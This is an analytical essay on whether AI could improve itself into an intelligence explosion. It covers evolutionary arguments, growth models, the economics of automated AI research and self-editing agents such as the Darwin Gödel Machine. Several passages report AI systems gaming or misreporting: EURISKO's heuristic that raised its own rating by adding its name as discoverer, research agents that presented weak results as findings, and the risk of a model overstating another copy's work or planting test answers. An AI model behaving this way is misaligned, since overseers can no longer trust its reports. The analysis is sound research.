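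This leaves open which method people would use. Birds showed that flight was possible, but aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore distinguished two versions of the argument. The "argument from problem difficulty" runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
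3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find it extremely difficult to build a machine of human-level intelligence.
4. If they do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. Engineers will therefore build such a machine before long.

The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces 3 and 4 with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation by which natural selection produced us. Running such algorithms would then produce systems with human-level intelligence.

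Shulman and Bostrom treat premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. The other premises, including the one about computing, are contested.

Premise 2 depends on what "non-hard" means. In the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The first scenario is like a fitness function that counts the ones in a string, while the second is like one that rewards only the complete string. Chalmers acknowledged that a critic could object that evolution depended on enormous luck or on a history too complex for us to duplicate, but he thought the argument made at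 least a prima facie case.

Premise 3 depends on engineers being good at solving the kinds of problems that evolution solved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this must come from outside the argument. They add that anyone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the argument, because they would already expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Progress in neural networks provides outside evidence of engineers' ability, but it is weak support for evolution as a method because those networks owe their abilities mostly to ordinary training.

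The argument from problem difficulty, if sound, supports seed AI as much as it supports artificial evolution. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms favours evolving a mind over designing one, and its extra premise is demanding. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward simulation of our evolutionary past would need far more computing power than even a century of steady hardware progress would supply.

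The premise about computing is more plausible than that estimate suggests, because natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites. Natural selection also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the results of earlier mutations to predict the effects of similar ones. An engineer could avoid most of this and use mains electricity instead of evolving the chemistry that powers a cell. Shulman and Bostrom thought these advantages would greatly reduce the computing needed, but found no good way to estimate by how much.

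Chalmers expected that if artificial evolution reached the human level, it would continue beyond it, since people could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. This offers a way around a gap in Good's argument, because continued selection might produce a better successor even if an evolved machine could not improve on its own design. But a path of rewarded steps would have to extend past human intelligence. Chalmers allowed that we might be at a local maximum, with no easy route from minds like ours to better ones, though he found this implausible.

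### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The most developed modern proposal in this tradition is Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which called for an "AI-generating algorithm" that starts from simple ingredients and learns how to produce general AI, meaning AI about as smart as humans or smarter. The proposal does not try to repeat the history of life. Clune contrasted it with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually combine them. His incomplete list of candidate components has dozens of items, such as attention mechanisms, external memory and planning algorithms. These components interact in ways that are hard to predict, and he wrote that even the notable attempts to combine them had used only about six to thirteen.

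Clune expected learned designs to surpass hand-designed ones mainly because of the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program the whole system by hand, with poor results. They then hand-designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to learn the entire system from images, which improved performance and worked for more tasks. The same happened in speech recognition and translation. Clune expected learning to take over the design of learning systems next. At the time, an algorithm had already found the architecture of the network with the best published result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

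An AI-generating algorithm has three parts, which Clune calls pillars. The most familiar is the search for architectures, in which an outer loop proposes ways of wiring a network, trains each one, and keeps those that learn well. Clune thought it daunting to design by hand anything as complex as an animal brain, which consists of many different modules in a particular arrangement.

Another part learns the learning algorithm itself. In one method, an outer loop sets the weights of a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into it and so carries information forward in time. The weights then stay fixed while the network works on a new task, but it can still learn because its changing activity stores what has happened so far. Clune compared this to evolution, which took a very long time to produce brains that learn quickly. The outer loop can be slow and wasteful as long as the learner it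 produces needs only a few examples of a new problem. On small problems, he and his colleagues had evolved networks that learned when to switch their own learning on and off, so that new skills did not overwrite old ones.

The third part generates the environments in which the learners train, and Clune considered it the hardest and least studied. An early attempt, POET, automatically builds a curriculum of obstacle courses, starting with a simulated robot on an easy one. Once the robot does well, the program copies the course with small changes, such as wider gaps or taller tree stumps. It discards any new course that is too hard for every robot in the population or too easy for any of them. A copy of the robot that does best on the new course starts training there. Robots can later move between courses, so a skill learned on one may restart progress on another where training had stalled.

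Clune also argues that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution on Earth has already done it. That is too strong. The human mind shows that such a process can succeed, but we can't tell from one success how often it would fail, which is the same question raised about premise 2.

He also insisted that AI-generating algorithms are not an "evolutionary approach". The outer loop could use evolution, but it could also use methods that calculate which way to adjust each parameter. He worried that colleagues who had rejected evolutionary methods would dismiss his idea without considering it. If his proposal succeeded, it would show that a mind can be generated instead of designed, but not necessarily by copying, mutating and selecting.

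Clune thought his route was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He expected the manual approach to produce better systems in the near to middle term because it uses computing power more efficiently. Language models have since complicated this contrast. They learn from data many abilities that researchers once expected to build separately, which fits the trend he described. But people designed their architecture and training procedure and wrote most of the text they learn from. Clune had also suggested that an environment generator could draw on the internet for its tasks, which would make the process faster but more dependent on human material.

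### The assumptions behind artificial evolution

Artificial evolution needs enough computing power to run all its trials. Evaluating the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, although scoring a string of bits takes almost no time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that to score a candidate mind, a computer may have to simulate its development, learning and thinking. Clune hoped to avoid needing "a planet-sized computer" by working out which features of natural evolution mattered and leaving out the rest. He predicted that this would reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but he left open whether enough computing power would be available before the manual approach succeeded.

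The environment must be rich enough to require general intelligence. Programs that play against copies of themselves have become extremely good at Go, but Clune pointed out that no amount of Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry. Natural environments kept growing richer because organisms created opportunities for one another, as trees did for vines and canopy butterflies. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex things, and Clune thought that an open-ended supply of challenges was the more promising route to general AI.

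It is unclear how realistic such an environment has to be. A sceptic could insist on something close to the world of our ancestors, which would take far more computation to simulate than an abstract one. Shulman and Bostrom think an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably do better than a copy of nature. Putting evolving programs into robots would remove the need to simulate physics, but the trials would run at the speed of the physical world, and important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. The choice of environment could also affect the character of the resulting AI. Clune warns that competition as ruthless as nature's might produce violence, jealousy and deception, because those traits help a competitor to survive.

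The fitness function has to reward generality from the start. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, as every incomplete string does in the Needle task, so the test would give no guidance until something about as intelligent as a child existed. A smoother measure might instead lead the search into a dead end. Clune argues that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. Microwave ovens, for example, came from work on radar, and nobody would have invented them by rewarding devices that heated food slightly faster.

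One response is to drop the goal, as in Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform. It has solved some problems on which pursuing the goal directly gets stuck. Clune thought novelty alone would not be enough, because organisms in nature also compete within each niche. He suggested rewarding an environment generator for challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard and on which experienced learners improve faster than beginners, but he admitted that he did not know what the right reward was.

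Finally, the case for artificial evolution requires that the evolution of human intelligence was not a fluke. Our existence cannot show this directly, because every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rarely that happens. If Hard Intelligence is true, even a perfect simulation of the early Earth would almost certainly not produce intelligent life, and engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets to have a reasonable chance of producing it once.

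## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

An evolutionary search can keep using the same procedure for as long as there is funding for the computing, but a seed AI has to get better at improving itself. Its prospects therefore depend on how much each gain in ability contributes to the next. A simple equation shows where proponents and sceptics disagree.

### A simple growth model

Let I stand for a system's ability, expressed as one number, and suppose that it grows according to

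dI/dt = c·Iʳ

The constant c sets the overall speed of improvement. The exponent r is the returns to self-improvement, or how much further improvement a given gain in ability yields. Doubling ability multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ʳ. The table below assumes I = 1 at the start and c = 1 per year.

| r | Ability after one year | Ability after ten years | Years taken by the first three doublings |
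|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite from year two | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

If r is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is two years for r = 1.5. Since no real system becomes infinitely capable, r can stay above 1 only for a limited period, and the model does not predict how much ability will rise before r falls.

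The model is crude in other ways too. It treats ability as one quantity, although a program might become much better at speeding up code and no better at deciding what to work on. The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure ability. The same progress is exponential (r = 1) when measured by I but linear (r = 0) when measured by the logarithm of I. And the equation leaves out the people and chips that contribute to progress, so nobody can read r off a graph of improving AI systems.

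### The evidence from brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the quantity in dispute the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that historical observations could count against it. He discussed evidence including the record of chess programs and the evolution of the human brain.

Human ancestors evolved larger and larger brains. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours further growth only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. If each addition had been worth less than the one before, growth should soon have stopped. Yudkowsky therefore read the long increase in brain size as evidence that the marginal benefit of a larger brain was rising, presumably because improvements in the brain's wiring let it make better use of extra tissue.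 He warned against treating the increase as a direct measure of how intelligence depends on brain size.

The argument makes it less likely that returns to intelligence fall off sharply just below the human level. However, the benefit here is reproductive success, and an animal only slightly cleverer than its rivals may gain a lot by outwitting them. Better food could also have made a large brain easier to sustain. And our ancestors did not design their own brains, so their history contains no example of the feedback that r describes.

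### One architecture or many tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one improvement could do so much. He held that ability comes from many accumulated tools and pieces of knowledge, rather than from one architecture whose redesign would improve everything at once. On this view, a program that finds a better way to search its memory must still learn most of what it needs to know about chemistry or contract law bit by bit. Improving one tool does little to help the program find the others, so r is low for any single program, even if the economy as a whole keeps growing.

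Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Their main question was whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom".

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports his view with a good example, the speed at which programs had recently improved at Go. One learning method had overtaken centuries of accumulated human skill. But he noted that this involved nothing he would call seed AI, so the example shows that ability can rise quickly, not that self-improvement causes the rise. Go also has exact rules and an immediate, free test of success, unlike chemistry and contract law.

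Language models provide some evidence for each side. A single training procedure now yields some competence in chemistry, law and programming together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine must acquire each tool separately. Yet the procedure mostly extracts knowledge that people accumulated and wrote down, and Hanson had said that ability comes from such a stock of knowledge.

### Whether the environment is the bottleneck

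The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence is situational and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought that our intelligence is currently limited by our environment rather than our brains, and that most of it lies outside our heads, in our civilisation. If so, a better brain would gain little on its own. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected human intelligence to keep increasing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace, as in science generally. In the growth model, a linear pace means that r is about 0.

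Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. His reply is effective because no amount of schooling turns a chimpanzee into an engineer, so the differences between its brain and ours must matter a great deal. Yudkowsky also observed that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517. This comparison helps Chollet more than Yudkowsky, because those people had brains like ours and the change came from everything around the brains.

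The best reply to Chollet may be that an AI can take over much of this external intelligence. A language model absorbs a large part of a civilisation's written knowledge in training, and its owners can then run thousands of copies that divide up work as people do. But reading can't give it results that nobody has found yet. It needs experiments for those, so for an AI that works on AI, Chollet's environmental bottleneck is the number of experiments it can run.

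Chollet also appealed to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no search method beats brute force on random instances of a problem. Aaronson, a computer scientist, strongly objected to drawing useful conclusions from a theorem he considers trivial. Unlike random instances, the problems that interest people have structure that a search can exploit, as when a bit string is scored by how many of its bits are correct.

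### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for the hypothesis that artificial agents will improve themselves and soon surpass ordinary people in intelligence by orders of magnitude. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), he argues that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". In the working paper (Thorstad 2022), he had called the same assumptions "implausible". The later wording is easier to defend, because he needs only to show that proponents of the assumptions have not made their case.

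Two of his reasons bear directly on r. One is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. The other is that growth runs into bottlenecks, where one slow part of a process holds up the rest.

The historical record supports him on the first point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. They describe progress with a standard model from the economics of innovation:

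dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder each proportional gain becomes as technology advances. If β is positive and L stays fixed, the growth rate of technology falls.

In agriculture, however, a better seed drill does not produce more researchers. Better AI algorithms might. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research labour rises in proportion to A because the same chips can do the work of more researchers. Replacing L with A gives

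dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

This is the simple growth model with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and growth accelerates, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, then r is 0.8 and growth slows. Thorstad's first reason therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. Doing so also requires an estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the supply of researchers grows.

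In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked for such an estimate in the record of how research effort has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that once AI systems automate AI research and development, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research, how far software is from its limits, and the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel.

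The agreement between these two studies is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, both rely heavily on the same estimates, published by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. The historical record also comes from a period when people did the research, using more chips every year, so it cannot directly show what would happen if AI did the research with a fixed number of chips.

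### Bottlenecks

Eth and Davidson consider two bottlenecks. Training a new AI system takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. In the growth model with r = 1.5, the tenth doubling of ability takes about nine days, so a system that had to wait months for each new version of itself would fall behind that curve long before then. They reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A laboratory that needs a tenth of the computing to train a model of the same quality can finish in a tenth of the time.

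The reply assumes that algorithmic gains still work without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many of these gains depend on scale, and illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If chips had stopped improving, they might have looked for other kinds of algorithms.

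Uneven progress causes a similar problem. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a thousandfold improvement would not quite double the efficiency of the whole run. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part uses most of the computing. They suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less with the basic design of a network. A spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the harder part.

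### An estimate for current AI

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough now. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would speed up even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to full automation. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

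1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Going by the past relation between computing and scores, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
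3. The last quantity is the increase in research effort that each additional point brings. They found almost no direct evidence about it.

With a return to research of 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. A doubling of efficiency yields 4.5 points, so each point must add about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to keep up the pace, Anthropic would need to get about 15% more research done with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7.

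The researchers then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the feedback dies away.

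This calculation is fragile. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. But the 9% figure is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each point has been rising, so the current figure could be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list for the growth of algorithmic efficiency is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18%.

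Two of the researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. In a 2026 note for METR, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate is more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling the dispute. AI companies could measure its weakest number, the effect of a more capable model on how much research gets done.

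### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It also gives figures on the use of computing power and on the oversight of AI agents, meaning language models with a scaffold that lets them carry out long tasks. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

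Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic compiled the index from records such as Slack messages and internal documents, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. A model might overstate what another copy of itself contributed, and a change in how staff write up their work could also move the figure. But generous rating alone could explain the rise from under 1% to 26% only if the raters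 became much more generous within six months.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. Work that people and AI do together has presumably sped up too, but the index does not show by how much.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The gain is smaller for measures closer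 to actual progress, as one would expect if bottlenecks absorb much of the benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become one such bottleneck.

Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI figures in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending that much suggests that the researchers find the tools useful, but the chart doesn't show what the spending contributed to their research.

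Outside evaluators have had trouble checking such reports. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly suited to the purpose as worded, and people find such effects hard to judge. METR's staff saw confidential material for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even people with access to such records therefore do not know how to work out a rate of progress from them.

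### Whether agents can do open-ended research

Whether AI can take over the remaining human share depends on the kind of work people still do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for experiments, and web access. The paper's original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

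The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their hypotheses on small hand-built or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

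Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is inconsistent, but these scores are far below the borderline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, nearly all the same faults appeared, so the result does not depend on one company's model. Both companies have since released stronger models.

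Anthropic's own evidence on research judgment is more favourable. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is compatible with the less favourable evidence, because choosing well at a given point in somebody else's project is easier than noticing, days into one's own, that the whole approach has failed. If agents remain weak at noticing such failures, people will continue to choose the questions and abandon the dead ends, and their speed will limit the rest of the research.

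### A loop that runs through laboratories

These studies measure a different process from the one Yudkowsky originally pictured, in which a program rewrites its own source code. In today's laboratories, one cycle goes roughly as follows. Agents write code and run experiments, researchers decide which results to trust, and engineers build the successful changes into the procedure for the next training run. That run uses many chips for months and produces a new network, which the company tests and then installs in its agents. Apart from experiments with agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, no program in this cycle edits itself. Claude may write much of the code that trains its successor, but the successor's weights come from training.

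Economists would still count this as feedback, and so would Good, whose argument was about machines that design other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise states that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. It adds that AI doing a growing share of the work is not enough to show that the process sustains itself, because improvements from one cycle must also add to the capacity for the next.

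The loop can slow down at more points than a self-editing program could, but unlike such a program, it also brings in revenue. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models better even if the algorithms stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their equations and show that it makes acceleration easier to reach, though it works more slowly than feedback through software alone. It also makes the process depend on investors, power supplies and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from local residents ended at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States.

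## What self-rewriting programs have achieved

The self-improvement loop in AI laboratories relies on people and new training runs. In a smaller group of experiments, a program edits its own code and the edited version makes the next edit, which is closer to what Yudkowsky first pictured.

### EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, which used heuristics (rules of thumb) to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. AM could not alter its heuristics, but its successor, EURISKO, could. EURISKO stored its heuristics as objects in Lisp, the language it was written in. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, this let it generate, modify and test its own problem-solving strategies.

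EURISKO is best known for its success at a war game, Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Lenat won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet that EURISKO had helped to design, and won again the next year, although the organisers had changed the rules. But he had regularly reviewed the program's results and discarded the unpromising ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

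According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user's judgment of what was worth keeping. The program's own ratings were unreliable. Lenat described one heuristic that earned the highest possible rating by searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why such programs stopped making discoveries. AM had worked because a small change to a short Lisp expression often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. As it moved on to concepts with longer definitions, fewer of its changes produced anything meaningful. Heuristics written directly in Lisp were so long that almost any small change ruined them. EURISKO did better once each heuristic consisted of many small labelled parts, because small changes could again produce meaningful results.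 On this account, a program stalls when it has exhausted the discoveries that its representation makes easy, and it was Lenat who gave EURISKO its better representation.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models reduce this difficulty because they can often propose a sensible edit to ordinary code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent, built on language models, that rewrites its own scaffold. Clune was one of the researchers, and the design reflects his interest in open-endedness.

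1. An archive starts with a single agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another that can display a file or overwrite the whole of it.
2. The system picks parents from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. If α is the share of test tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents.
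3. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks and, if it shows basic competence, fifty more. On the harder benchmark, the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
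6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system then returns to step 2.

The formula in step 2 keeps one successful agent from dominating the search by lowering an agent's weight as it has more working children. If two agents have no children, one that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents if the other still has none.

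Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real Python project, often by changing several files, and hidden tests check the result. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

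During the search, however, the system tested its Polyglot agents on only fifty tasks, where the best one scored 38.0%. The original agent scored about 14% on both the fifty tasks and the full benchmark. Picking the top scorer out of dozens favours agents that happen to suit the chosen tasks, so the best agent's lower score on the full benchmark is a fairer measure. The 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified also comes from a subset that guided the search, and may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

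The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose scores the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best proprietary agents.

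### Whether self-editing made the difference

Any search over scaffolds might have found a better file editor, so Zhang and colleagues tested what self-editing and the archive contributed by running versions of the system without them.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
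| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows the test of recursive self-improvement, in which the original agent made every edit. The system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement needed no recursion. The remaining 11 and 10 points suggest that improved agents made better edits. The Polyglot gap was much larger than the variation among three runs of the full system. About 51% of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing.

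Both versions ran for the same number of iterations, but their budgets differed. A full run on SWE-bench Verified took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run in which the original agent made the edits cost about $10,000. With equal spending, the cheaper version could have made more than twice as many edits, although its progress had slowed early in the run.

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next one. The archive also preserves agents that become useful only later. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

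Some of the gains carried over to other language models. The search had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly, gaining only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These Polyglot gains are too small to support a claim of general improvement, although Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence of it.

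They also checked for cheating, because the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task and could have put answers into the agent's code. They inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The agent could not edit everything that affected its improvement. Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and left changes to those rules for future work. The weights of the language models also stayed fixed.

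### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing agents' benchmark scores with the best scores their descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.285 on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stagnated, while some weaker agents had descendants that did well.

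Part of this mismatch may be noise, since an agent's score on a few dozen tasks is an imprecise measure even of its programming ability. The proposed remedy addresses both problems by adding up the successes of an agent and all its descendants and dividing by the total number of attempts. Suppose one agent passes five tests out of ten and its two children pass three each, while another passes four and its two children pass six each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent, but the new measure gives it 11 out of 30 and the second 16 out of 30. The new measure's correlation with later success was 0.778 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.626 on Polyglot.

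Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew the true potential of every lineage could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs take no resources and every edit takes the same amount. These conditions remove much of what makes the original problem hard, because a Gödel machine runs only once and uses part of that run to search for proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has to estimate each lineage's potential from the descendants produced so far.

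In a direct comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor began with the same agent, used the same models and ran 800 test evaluations. On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, the agent improved from 40.0% to 53.3% under the Darwin Gödel Machine and to 56.7% under its successor, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, it improved from 20.3% to 27.1% and 30.5%, respectively. The reduction in computing time is more convincing. The successor needed 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231 on the SWE-bench sample, and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot, because it creates and tests agents in parallel and starts a new step on each processor as soon as the previous one ends.

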